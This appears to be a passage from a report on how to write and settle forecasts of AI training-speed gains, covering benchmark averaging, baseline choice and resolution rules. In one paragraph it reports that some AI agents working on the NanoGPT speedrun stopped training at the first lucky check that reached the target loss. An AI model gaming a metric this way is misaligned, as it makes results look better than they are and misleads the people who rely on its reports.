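| Geometric mean | about 7.5 | no |
| Arithmetic mean | 23.8 | yes |

If every benchmark must show a tenfold speedup, the least popular task on the list can be enough to make the claim fail. If the arithmetic mean is used instead, one very large speedup can outweigh all the other results. The mean also depends on whether it is taken over the speedups or over the fractions of the earlier times that the later runs took. Those fractions were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/100, which average about 0.24, so by that calculation training became only 4.2 times faster. Someone who ran all five benchmarks in a row would find the same speedup if each had originally taken the same time.

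The geometric mean multiplies the factors and takes the fifth root:

(2 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 100)^(1/5) = 24,000^(1/5) ≈ 7.5

The geometric mean gives the same answer whether each ratio is written as old time over new or new over old, and doubling any one factor has the same effect as doubling any other. This makes it the best single summary of the overall speedup. But an outlier can still push it past the threshold of ten. If the last factor were 420 instead of 100, the geometric mean would pass ten even though three of the five benchmarks were still at four or below.

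The size of outliers doesn't affect the median. With an odd number of benchmarks, a median factor of at least 10 means the same as a majority of benchmarks reaching a factor of 10. With ten benchmarks, requiring that median is slightly stricter than the example forecast's rule. If five factors were exactly 10 and the other five were 1, the forecast would be true but the median would be 5.5.

AlgoPerf combines its workloads with performance profiles, which compare each entry with the fastest one. For each workload, the organisers divide an entry's time by the best time anyone achieved. The profile, ρ(τ), is the share of workloads on which that ratio is no more than τ. The score is the average height of the profile between τ = 1 and τ = 4:

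score = (1/3) × ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ

In the five-benchmark case, the later system is fastest on every workload, so it scores 1. The earlier system is within a factor of two on one workload, a factor of three on two workloads and a factor of four on three workloads. Its profile is 0 up to τ = 2, 0.2 from 2 to 3 and 0.4 from 3 to 4, which gives a score of 0.2.

AlgoPerf ignores everything beyond a factor of four, so the scores would be the same if the factors of 10 and 100 were both 5. That limit is sensible for ranking competing methods, because it keeps one very bad workload from dominating the result, but it means the score can't be used to detect a tenfold speedup. An entry's score can also drop when a faster one is added, even though its own times haven't changed.

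Counting successes, as the example forecast does, is easier to explain and check than any of the averages, but a group of similar benchmarks can decide the outcome. On MLPerf's November 2026 list, successes on the five language models alone could satisfy an "at least half" rule. The panel should therefore choose equal numbers of image and language benchmarks and require some successes in each field.

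### When nobody has run the benchmark

Some of the ten benchmarks will probably have no recent times. Even in MLPerf's current suite, only NVIDIA's platform had results on all seven benchmarks in November 2026. Suppose that by 2030 people have run six of the panel's ten benchmarks, and training is at least ten times faster on four of them. The forecast is false if the panel counts the missing benchmarks as failures, because four out of ten is not a majority, but true if it leaves them out, because four out of six is.

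Leaving out benchmarks with missing results could overstate the speedup, because companies keep running the benchmarks on which they expect to do well, and those are likely to have the largest speedups. But counting every missing result as a failure is too harsh, since companies may have stopped running a benchmark only because they lost interest in it.

The fairest solution is to pay for a training run. It doesn't have to use the largest cluster, because any run that reaches the target in a tenth of the baseline time is enough to confirm a tenfold speedup. A slower run is less conclusive, because a larger cluster might have been faster.

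With these rules, the panel can write a suite clause:

Before the forecast opens, the panel publishes a pool of suitable benchmarks, half in image recognition and half in language processing, and draws five from each half at random. Panel members disclose their employers and any stake in the outcome. The panel stores the data, code and scoring programs, and the list of benchmarks never changes. The times on different benchmarks may come from different systems. The forecast comes true if the speedup factor is at least 10 on five or more benchmarks, including at least two in each field. If a benchmark has no qualifying result by the deadline, the panel pays for a run and counts the benchmark as a failure only if that run falls short or nobody can carry it out.

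A panel that tried to follow this clause in late 2025 would have found only one image-recognition benchmark left in MLPerf, RetinaNet. It would have had to find the other four elsewhere and probably pay for their baseline times.

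## Choosing the baseline year

A panel that pays for its own baseline runs has to decide how much to optimize them for speed. This can matter more than which year it picks. The first people to optimize training speed on a benchmark often find huge time savings within months, and all of those savings count as progress if the baseline predates them.

### Score, time and hardware

A baseline year can supply a score to match, the time it took to reach that score, and the hardware available then. For OpenAI's 168-hour GPT-2 run in 2019, Willison quotes Karpathy's figure of 0.256525 on CORE, a score that combines 22 language tests. CORE is newer than GPT-2, but researchers could score the model years later because OpenAI had released it. However, nobody can now time the 2019 run under better rules.

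A forecaster can keep an old score and estimate the rest, but the result depends on what the estimate holds fixed. METR cites both Whitfill's figure of a 707-fold speedup since the original GPT-2 and Hans Gundlach's estimate that the cost fell about 75-fold. Their estimates of compute savings are closer, at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

The earlier clauses fix the score and the hardware for the example forecast, but its baseline time still comes from whichever run happened to reach that score.

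### Why record scores come with slow times

A team trying to set an accuracy record has no reason to train quickly and may never publish a training time. If it does publish one, that time comes from a schedule designed for accuracy.

Such a schedule can slow a run's progress even towards targets well below its final score. Models tend to perform best only once the learning rate has fallen to its final value. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, note that a longer schedule can delay a run in reaching a given score, because the parameters keep fluctuating for longer. Someone who wants only that score can shorten the schedule and finish much sooner without any new technique.

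### The DAWNBench ImageNet records

DAWNBench shows how quickly times can fall once people start competing on speed. The target was 93% top-5 accuracy throughout. These are the entries in DAWNBench's *imagenet training* table that beat every earlier one:

| Date | Best time | Hardware | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 10 days 4 hours | 8 K80 chips | first entry |
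| December 2017 | 44 hours 28 min | 8 P100 chips | 5.5 times |
| January 2018 | 14 hours 38 min | 8 V100 chips | 3.0 times |
| March 2018 | 12 hours 27 min | one Cloud TPU | 1.2 times |
| April 2018 | 30 min 43 s | half a TPUv2 pod | 24 times |
| September 2018 | 18 min 6 s | 128 V100 chips | 1.7 times |
| December 2018 | 9 min 22 s | 128 V100 chips | 1.9 times |
| May 2019 | 2 min 43 s | 128 V100 chips | 3.4 times |
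| March 2020 | 2 min 38 s | 16 Alibaba Cloud machines | 1.03 times |

To compare periods of different lengths, a forecaster can convert each speedup factor into an annual rate:

annual rate = (speedup factor)^(1 ÷ number of years)

A tenfold speedup in five years needs an annual rate of about 1.6.

| Starting point | Speedup factor by March 2020 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017, first entry | 5,560 | 35 |
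| April 2018, best entry | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| May 2019, best entry | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Moving the start date by six months cuts the annual speedup from 35-fold to 3.6-fold. Over five more years, a 3.6-fold annual speedup would make training about 600 times faster, which is already hard to believe. A 35-fold annual speedup would make it more than 50 million times faster, and ImageNet training would take about three microseconds.

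*DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) describes the first entries, which the organisers used as a baseline, as reasonably optimised code from popular open-source frameworks on state-of-the-art hardware. Six months later the best time was 477 times shorter. Part of that gain came from using a much larger and newer machine, and part from switching from ResNet-152 to ResNet-50, which has a third as many layers.

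Comparing runs on the same type of machine separates the effect of tuning from that of new hardware. On one Amazon server with eight V100s, the best time fell from 14 hours 38 minutes in January 2018 to 2 hours 57 minutes in April, a fivefold speedup in three months. The April entry used fast.ai's technique of starting training with shrunken images. By February 2019, the best time on that type of server was 1 hour 45 minutes, only 1.7 times faster after another ten months.

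Times on the other DAWNBench tasks also fell quickly at first. The early times below come from Petrik and an archived DAWNBench leaderboard, and the final ones from Stanford DAWN.

| Task | October 2017 to April 2018 | April 2018 to the last record |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 477 times | 11.7 times in 23 months |
| CIFAR10 (small images) | 52 times | 17 times in 20 months |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 10 times | 2.4 times in 11 months |

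Late gains can still be large. Between September 2018 and May 2019, the record for training on ImageNet became 6.7 times faster, with 128 chips of the same type used both times. Teams had by then spent less time tuning clusters of that size than single servers, which may be why so much was left to gain. A baseline that is well tuned for eight chips can therefore be badly tuned for 128.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

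The NanoGPT speedrun is a cleaner test because its rules fix the hardware. It also concerns language rather than images.

The 45-minute baseline was Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which was not designed to set a speed record. According to the record list in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), somebody cut the time to 31.4 minutes nine days later by tuning the learning rate and changing how the model keeps track of word order. By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes, and the run needed 0.73 billion tokens of text, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's.

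| Starting point | Time then | Speedup factor by March 2026 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, first entry | 45 minutes | 31 | 6.6 |
| February 2025, after a change in timing rules | 2.997 minutes | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Someone who extrapolated the early-start rate for five years would expect a speedup of more than 12,000 times. The late-start rate gives about 32.

For its April 2026 analysis, METR used an AI coding tool to help classify all 77 records by how original the idea was and where it came from. An "imported" idea came directly from a paper or software library, an "adapted" one needed significant changes, and an "invented" one originated in the speedrun.

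| Source of the idea | Contribution to the 31-fold speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | 3.0 times |
| Invented | 1.6 times |

The contributions multiply to about 32, close to the total. The first 20 records mostly applied methods that researchers were already using elsewhere, and only one, the Muon training method, was an invention. A third of the later records were inventions.

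The ideas were also rated on a separate scale from "shallow" to "breakthrough". Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, so deep ones contributed a factor of only about 1.5 to the 31-fold speedup. These ratings are judgements, and a shallow idea can depend on someone else's deep one. For example, one record made training 30% faster mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library that is sophisticated but was easy to adopt.

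The imported ideas suggest how slow the baseline was for its time. If all of them had been available in May 2024, a team could in principle have started at about 6.7 minutes instead of 45. The remaining speedup would be about 4.7-fold, or 2.3-fold a year, close to the rate measured from the late start. This estimate somewhat overstates what was possible in 2024, because some of the imported software, including FlexAttention, came out during the contest.

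Similar speedups seem possible on tasks that have had no speed contest before. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a new contest to train a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The record on a single chip has fallen from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup.

Starting late makes the baseline fairer, but the trend is still unreliable. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the speedrun record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in a single step by giving the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. From the late start in February 2025 to that record, the speedup is 27-fold, or about 6.6-fold a year, which happens to equal the rate from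 the early start to March 2026.

### Gains over well-tuned baselines

Speedups look very different when researchers tune the old method as carefully as the new one. Kaddour and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 for six methods meant to speed up language model training. Some skipped or copied parts of the model, some chose which examples to learn from, and some changed how the parameters were updated. Kaddour and colleagues used the methods to train two older language models, BERT and T5, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours.

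Several earlier papers contain an unfair comparison. Suppose a new method and the baseline both have a learning-rate schedule of 100,000 steps, but the new method's steps are quicker, so it finishes in eight hours instead of ten. If researchers compare the models after eight hours, the new method has completed its schedule and the baseline hasn't. The baseline's learning rate is still too high, so its score is worse than it would have been if the researchers had planned an eight-hour run.

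Kaddour and colleagues gave every method the same time budget and made the learning rate fall to its final value exactly when the time ran out. Most of the new methods' advantages over the baseline disappeared. The best of them was layer stacking, which trains a shallow model and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. With six hours of training, a T5 model trained this way scored 38.9 on a test of following written instructions, while the baseline scored 34.2. With 24 hours, the stacked model again scored 38.9, but the baseline scored 39.5.

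Those were small models on single chips, and some newer methods have held up better. Muon, for example, has since spread from the NanoGPT speedrun to large models such as Kimi K2.

In the first AlgoPerf competition, Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the winner, a version of a method called Distributed Shampoo, had an average lead of 28% over the baseline, which is a speedup factor of at most 1.4. Both had five tuning trials on each workload, repeated five times. The winner was 2.3 times as fast as the baseline at predicting the properties of molecules, but only 1.05 times as fast on one of the speech-recognition workloads. On ResNet-50, neither reached the target reliably, so both are counted in the average as having finished at the time limit.

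The gain is much smaller than DAWNBench's mainly because the AlgoPerf baseline contained far less waste. The organisers had already tuned it for the same workloads and time limits. Entrants also couldn't use more chips, a smaller model or faster software, and each method had to work on eight different tasks. DAWNBench's 477-fold speedup includes savings from all of these sources.

A longer contest also accumulates more improvements. AlgoPerf's 28% gain came from one change of method, whereas the NanoGPT total combines 76 successive improvements that each made training about 4.6% faster on average. AlgoPerf's gain is therefore large for a single step.

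*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a single setting can distort such comparisons. Many papers had claimed that new methods trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard method. Much of this work used a common recipe from GPT-3 as its baseline. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. With everything carefully tuned, no new method was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage was only about 1.1 times. They measured speed in tokens rather than hours, so the gain in wall-clock time could be a little smaller if the new methods take longer per step.

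### Is a slow baseline ever the right one?

A forecaster might reasonably want to keep the untuned time as the baseline. If researchers took ten days to train an ImageNet model in 2017 and half an hour in 2018, their waiting time fell, whatever the cause. Getting people to care about speed is also a kind of progress, and a tuned baseline leaves it out.

But a forecast with such a baseline mostly predicts whether anyone will try to speed up training on the benchmark. It could come true within months on a neglected benchmark and fail on a popular one where training methods had improved more. The example forecast covers ten benchmarks with different histories, so the panel needs baselines that have all had similar attention.

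### Remedies and their costs

**Rerunning the old result with equal tuning** deals with the problem directly, but it takes more computing than any other remedy. Kasimbeg and colleagues needed about 3,469 hours on an eight-chip machine to score each entry under the parallel-tuning rules, and about 49,240 hours for the whole competition. They suggest cutting the number of repeats from five to three, which would reduce the computing by 40%.

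Expert labour may cost more than the machines. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives an estimate of roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, for each 1% speedup in the NanoGPT contest. At that rate, doubling a baseline's speed would take about 70 such steps and cost around $175,000 per benchmark. The estimate is very uncertain, and a fresh baseline should be much cheaper to improve because the first big gains are usually the easiest.

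Methods tuned equally well may also need different settings. Wen and colleagues found that the best value for weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the Lion method but 0.1 for AdamW. If the panel used either value for both methods, it would handicap one of them.

The old and new code should run on the same machine, because even chips of the same model can give different times. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds, which beat the previous one by 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. On another company's H100s, the previous record's code took 85.9 seconds instead of about 81.8, a difference about seven times as large as the improvement.

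**Averaging several years** takes little work if the times already exist, but it does little to correct a weak baseline. DAWNBench's best ImageNet times at the end of 2017, 2018 and 2019 were 44 hours 28 minutes, 9 minutes 22 seconds and 2 minutes 43 seconds. Their ordinary mean is almost 15 hours, so the March 2020 record would count as a 339-fold speedup, nearly all of it due to the slow 2017 time. The geometric mean gives a 15-fold speedup and the median gives 3.6-fold. The panel would still have to choose between these, and the result would no longer measure how much faster training had become since any particular year.

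The panel could fit a straight line to the logarithms of past record times and use the line's value for the baseline year. This smooths out lucky and unlucky records, but it needs several years of data and gives a poor estimate if progress was much faster at the start. A line through all nine DAWNBench records gives 5.2 hours for April 2018, when the actual record was 31 minutes. Using that figure would make the later speedup look ten times larger than it was. A line through only the last five records gives about 26 minutes, much closer to the actual record, but someone has to decide which early records to ignore.

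**The forecast should include the baseline times.** Publishing them takes little effort and lets critics point out a slow baseline before it can affect the result, although publication alone doesn't correct it. It also prevents confusion. For example, Petrik gives DAWNBench's original ImageNet time as 10 days, 10 hours and 42 minutes, but the results table lists 10 days and 4 hours, the time that gives the 477-fold speedup.

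The panel should keep the baseline code as well as the recorded training time. According to Jordan, when the NanoGPT organisers changed their timing rules in early 2025, they reran the latest record, and its time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. Without the code, they would have had to compare times measured under different rules.

### A baseline clause for the example forecast

The best affordable option is probably to let other people do the tuning. DAWNBench and the NanoGPT speedrun both removed a great deal of waste in their first six to eight months, mostly through the work of outside entrants. The panel could hold a similar contest before the forecast opens and use the winning times as its baselines:

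After setting the targets, the panel holds a public speed contest on all ten benchmarks from January to June 2026, with a prize for each. Entrants may use only methods that were published and chips that were available to customers by the end of 2025. They must publish their code, their hardware and the number of tuning trials. The baseline time is the fastest qualifying result, calculated from repeat runs as in the target clause. If a benchmark gets fewer than three entries, the panel also tunes the best published 2025 method itself, on a budget it announces in advance, and uses the faster result. The panel publishes the baseline times and stores the code before the forecast opens. If the timing rules change later, it reruns the stored code under the new rules.

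The contest can't remove all hindsight, because an entrant might use a trick from 2026. That would make the baseline slightly too fast and the forecast slightly harder to fulfil, but the error is much smaller than those in the DAWNBench table. The prizes also have to be large enough to attract teams with big clusters, at least on benchmarks that MLPerf doesn't already cover.

In the invented ImageNet case, the 2025 run reached 90% accuracy in 60 hours and the 2030 run took 10 hours. If the contest made the 2025 method twice as fast, the baseline would be 30 hours and the speedup factor would fall from 6 to 3. If the contest produced the fivefold gain that DAWNBench entrants found on a single server in early 2018, the baseline would be 12 hours and the factor would be 1.2.

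## Writing, forecasting and settling the question

The clauses so far settle five of the six details that the example forecast left open. The sixth is who decides whether the forecast came true. The resolution criteria, the written rules for judging the forecast, have to specify this before forecasting opens. Someone who gives the forecast a 40% chance is estimating how likely events are to satisfy those rules as written, whatever the panel meant by them.

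### How questions about AI go wrong

In 2019, forecasters who had spent a year writing questions about AI released the AI Forecasting Question Database, a set of 76 questions with detailed criteria. They also listed the ways such questions fail, including many of their own. The example forecast still has several of these faults.

The phrase "a public system" in the forecast is ambiguous. It could mean a system that anyone can rent and copy, or any system whose owner has published a training time. The hardware clause requires chips that customers can buy or rent, but no clause yet requires the team to release its code.

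Criteria can also fail to cover a possible outcome. The database's example is a question that resolves yes if a journal article finds commercial speech recognition more accurate than people. The criteria don't cover an article that finds it more accurate in business meetings but less accurate everywhere else. The example forecast has a similar gap, because the owner of a dataset might withdraw it before 2030.

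Some forecasting questions can resolve "yes" because of a trivial event that the writer didn't intend to count. A question about deaths in the South China Sea was meant to be about military conflict, but a warship accidentally hitting a fishing boat would have been enough. In a speed contest, the equivalent is doing some of the learning before the clock starts. In one NanoGPT record, the model received hints from short token sequences. A table of such hints takes time to build, so the criteria have to specify whether that time counts.

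Another trivial way to reach the target sooner is to check the score very often. Scores fluctuate from step to step, so a team that checks after every step has more chances to cross the target by luck. When METR set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, some tried stopping at the first check that reached the target loss. The contest's maintainer rejected this kind of change as brittle. The example forecast stops its clock at the first crossing, so the panel has to fix the checking schedule in advance.

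The database's creators also warn against thresholds that leave little uncertainty. If nearly everyone expects a 30-fold speedup, asking about a tenfold one yields very little information. The panel can avoid this by collecting probabilities for several thresholds, such as 3, 10, 30 and 100, and using the tenfold threshold for the headline forecast.

### When nobody runs the old benchmark

The most damaging fault in a training-speed forecast is an outcome that depends on an unrelated cause. The database includes a question about when an AI agent would beat people at Angry Birds without built-in knowledge. Few teams were interested in the yearly competition, and results had even got worse, so the answer depended on whether a capable team would try and hardly at all on what makes the game difficult.

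The same thing can happen to an old training benchmark, as MLPerf's dropped tests show. For a single benchmark with no paid run:

P(yes) = P(speedup is possible) × P(someone runs it, if it is possible)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the speedup is possible and a 50% chance that someone demonstrates it if it is, so the forecast should be 40%. If the forecast later rises to 60%, readers can't tell whether training methods have improved or a company has announced that it will enter. A "no" would also be weak evidence that the speedup was impossible. It has a 60% chance of happening, and in two-thirds of those cases (40 ÷ 60) the speedup was possible but nobody demonstrated it.

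The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteer AI researchers, formed in 2019 to deal with cases like this. Its founders gave the example of a forecast made in 2000 that by 2020 a program would learn to play Othello better than any human just by playing against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go this way, could very plausibly have produced such a program, but nobody had built one, so a strict judge would call the forecast wrong.

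The Council's solution is to change the question. Forecasters predict whether experts will be more than 95% confident that someone could have built the program with the technology of 2020 and a stated amount of resources. One question in the database, about an AI model scoring 70% on a high-school mathematics test, offers three routes to "yes":

- a credible report of that score on the original test
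- a council's judgement that a competent lab would be 95% likely to succeed if it tried
- a result on another test that the council is 95% confident is equally impressive

This removes the dependence on who happens to enter, but forecasters now have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology. The 95% bar also favours "no", since a speedup the judges think is 90% likely to have been possible counts as a failure. A lower bar would count more speedups that would have failed in practice. The result also depends on the stated resources, because a lab with unlimited money and engineers could do a great deal. And a council with enough volunteers has to exist at the deadline.

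Judges may also be overconfident, if the DeepSeek-V3 times are typical. A judge who had seen only the runs on 256 and 1,024 GB300 chips and fitted the earlier formula, a ÷ n + c, would have predicted 0.85 minutes on 10,240 chips. The real run took 1.38 minutes, 62% longer. The comparison is rough because different teams made these runs.

If the panel can pay for a run, the result is better evidence than an expert's opinion. Judges are still useful when the panel can rent only part of the cluster it needs. They would then estimate one number for a known task, which is much easier than the judgement that METR's pilot survey left to a hypothetical panel.

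### How similar forecasts turned out

Forecasters have tried to predict MLPerf results before. In the June 2022 round of MLPerf Training, Google won five benchmarks and NVIDIA won three. On a public forecasting site formerly called INFER, 27 forecasters then gave Google a 23% chance of winning the most benchmarks in the next round (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will Google score more wins than any other submitter*, 2022). Google did not win the most in that round.

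The criteria were mostly good. They specified the results table and the closed division, defined a win as the fastest time and counted a tie as a win for everyone in it. They also referred to a "December 2022 round", but the results came out in November. RAND settled the question on 14 November, two days before the question's listed closing date. Identifying the round as "the first round after v2.0" would have been safer than identifying it by month.

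The crowd did worse on the companion question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many total unique AI systems will Baidu and Alibaba submit* (2022). The crowd put 57% on five to nine systems, 34% on four or fewer and 9% on ten or more. The answer was four or fewer. The Brier score, one measure of forecast accuracy, adds up the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for what happened and 0 for the rest, so lower scores are better. The crowd scored 0.77 on this question, while equal odds on all three options would have scored 0.67. On the Google question it scored 0.11, compared with 0.5 for even odds.

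The instructions for the Baidu and Alibaba question used both "AI systems" and "AI models", but counting each row of the results table as one system prevented any dispute. Neither question was about how fast training would become. A company can lose its lead while getting faster, or submit nothing for commercial reasons.

Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) was closer to the subject. Forecasting closed in March 2021, ten months before the answer. The community forecast was 124 and the result was 121.13, an error of about 2.4%. How good that forecast was depends on the index's starting value. It would be poor if the index had started at 120 but good if it had started at 60. An index can combine several benchmarks into one number, but that number means little without the definition and the starting value.

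The wider record of such questions is mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions out of 111. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. On average, they scored only slightly better than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible range. A Metaculus employee objected that comparing these scores with the site's average was unfair because many of the questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known. Some of the worst errors on computing came from jumps in chip prices, which Prieto attributes to supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

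When a forecaster combines trends in chips and methods, errors in opposite directions can cancel out and make a bad forecasting model look accurate.

### Forecasts of algorithmic progress

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One question was how much more efficient ImageNet training would be than AlexNet's by the end of 2024 and 2030. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, converted the answers into yearly rates in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and compared them with Epoch AI's.

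| Forecaster | Orders of magnitude a year | Saving in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.09–0.20 | 2.8 to 10 times |
| Experts | 0.15–0.23 | 5.6 to 14 times |
| Epoch AI | 0.21–0.65 | 11 to 1,800 times |

A tenfold saving in five years requires 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, which is at the top of the superforecasters' range and just below the bottom of Epoch AI's. Another table in the same analysis gives Epoch AI's range as 0.35–0.75, which would put 0.20 further below it.

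The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's range is an 80% interval for language and vision methods together, based partly on research that came out after the tournament. The tournament's ranges run from the median forecaster's 5th percentile to the 95th, and cover only ImageNet.

The wording probably also explains part of the difference. The question relied on a table of results maintained by OpenAI, and forecasters noticed that nobody had submitted anything to it. Some low forecasts assumed that nobody would do more work on the problem, while some high ones extrapolated the 44-fold saving since AlexNet to 9,768-fold by 2030. These forecasters may have disagreed only about whether anyone would update the table, not about what would be possible.

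### A bet on compute efficiency

Bets usually have more precise wording because both sides could lose money. *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) is a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. A critic in the online discussion thought its forecasting model assumed implausibly fast progress in training methods, and offered a bet.

The critic bet that nobody would match Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind released in March 2022, while cutting training compute 3.5-fold for every year since its release. Matching meant broadly equivalent general performance, including on predicting Wikipedia text and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The critic would pay $5,000 if such a model appeared. Until then, the other side would pay the critic $500 a month from June 2025, for up to 60 months. The critic would break even after ten payments, when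 the required reduction in compute would be about 150-fold. By the last payment, it would be roughly 25,000-fold.

The terms sensibly fixed an earlier result to match, named two tests, excluded distilled models and let the other side choose an arbiter. But the phrases "broadly equivalent" and "optimized for such benchmarks beyond reason" left the arbiter a lot of discretion. The bet also depended on someone choosing to train a cheap copy of a 2022 model, which few companies have reason to do.

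Lifland replied that he probably wouldn't take those terms. He thought much of the progress in methods was in getting better results from the same or a larger budget, which a fixed target from 2022 would miss. Another commenter proposed GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as a test case, since V3 did better with about a sixth of the compute. The critic answered that GPT-4 had been inefficient and that the saving should have been ninefold over that period. They disagreed about the baseline, and people might disagree about DAWNBench's first entries in the same way.

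### Building a forecast from its parts

A forecaster can use the formula for training time to estimate each source of speedup separately, then multiply the estimates. The table gives illustrative five-year estimates for a benchmark with a well-tuned 2025 baseline. Each slow value is meant to have about a 10% chance of being too optimistic, and each fast value about a 10% chance of being too cautious.

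| Source of speedup | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Larger clusters | 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Better methods and software | 1.4 | 4 | 11 |
| Product | 3.5 | 27 | 194 |

For chips, the middle value is Epoch AI's 1.35-fold yearly growth compounded over five years, although that rate is for speed per dollar. The fast value is three doublings. For clusters, 2.2 is the earlier estimate of how much unlimited GB300s could improve the DeepSeek-V3 record, and the slow value allows for companies losing interest, as they did with FLUX.1. For methods, 1.4 is the largest gain that Wen and colleagues found over a carefully tuned baseline, and 11 is the low end of Epoch AI's range. The middle value of 4 lies between the low ends of the two tournament ranges.

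The bottom row overstates the uncertainty because the three sources are unlikely to all be slow at once. If they vary independently and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 80% range for the total speedup is roughly 8 to 94 times, and the chance of at least a tenfold speedup is about 85%.

That figure assumes that people make a serious attempt on the benchmark. Their effort determines how much of the gain in methods and software they achieve, so effort needs its own estimate.

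### How much effort people will spend

In July 2026, METR estimated how much work went into records in the NanoGPT speedrun. It interviewed two leading contributors, who reported spending about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also used an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from the record's code, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own.

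By this estimate, the whole contest had taken about 1,650 hours by April 2026, worth around $250,000. A 1% improvement cost roughly $200 at first and reached the $2,500 given earlier after about 19 records. To METR's surprise, the cost then stayed near that level while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half.

METR used this price to define an AI agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the researchers only on budgets below the horizon. If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, there will be no horizon.

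Six agents, each with a different model, started from a record of about 86 seconds and could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their code again. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the two horizons drop to $120 and $160. The Decoder points out that newer models could do much better.

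For a training-speed forecast, the price per improvement matters more than the horizon. At $2,500 for each 1% improvement, $250,000 spent on a benchmark buys 100 successive improvements, or about a 2.7-fold speedup. If agents reduced the price to $1,000, the same money would buy 250 improvements, or about a 12-fold speedup. The 12-fold figure is probably too high, because METR doubts that the price would stay constant over a much wider range. Still, cheap agents would make it more likely that someone works on an unfashionable benchmark.

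Suppose each benchmark has a 60% chance of a serious attempt, and that otherwise the panel's own run has a 40% chance of showing a tenfold speedup:

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.67

If the ten benchmarks were independent, the chance of at least five successes, with two or more in each field, would be about 89%. But they all depend on the same chips and many of the same methods, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. With perfect correlation, the chance would be 67%. A forecast between these figures, such as 75% or 80%, is reasonable on these assumptions. The 60% and 40% are guesses, and a forecaster who disagrees can change them and keep the rest of the approach.

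### The final text of the example forecast

With the remaining gaps filled, the example forecast reads:

> By the end of 2030, on at least five of ten named benchmarks, including at least two in image recognition and two in language processing, a public system will reach a 2025 target in at most a tenth of the best 2025 wall-clock time.

The resolution criteria are:

1. Benchmarks. Before forecasting opens, the panel publishes a pool of suitable benchmarks, half in each field. It draws five from each half at random, plus one reserve. A reserve replaces a benchmark only if nobody may lawfully use its data any more. The panel stores the data, code and scoring programs, and its members disclose their employers and any stake in the outcome.
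2. Target. For each benchmark, the panel publishes the highest score that the best published 2025 method reached in all five repeat runs. A later system must reach that score on every metric the benchmark uses, with the same training data and starting point. The model may be any kind and size.
3. Clock. Timing starts when the system first reads the training or held-out data and stops at the first scheduled check that meets the target. The panel publishes the schedule of checks. Starting the machines, reformatting the data and up to 20 minutes of model set-up don't count. Any step that learns or calculates something from the data for the model to use does count, even if it happens earlier.
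4. Repeats. A system's time is the average of five consecutive runs after dropping the fastest and slowest. For benchmarks that the panel has listed in advance as very expensive, it is the median of three consecutive runs. A run that misses the target counts as the slowest, and two misses disqualify the system. The team announces the runs before starting them.
5. Hardware. Teams may use any number of chips that customers could buy or rent, by the end of 2025 for the baseline and by the end of 2030 for the later system. They report the chips and the compute used.
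6. Baseline. The panel holds a public speed contest from January to June 2026 for methods published by the end of 2025. The fastest qualifying time is the baseline. If fewer than three teams enter a benchmark, the panel also tunes the best published method on a budget it has announced in advance, and uses the faster result. It publishes every baseline time and stores the code before forecasting opens.
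7. Evidence. A result counts if the team has published its times, logs and code by 31 December 2030. The best time up to that date counts, whenever the team achieved it.
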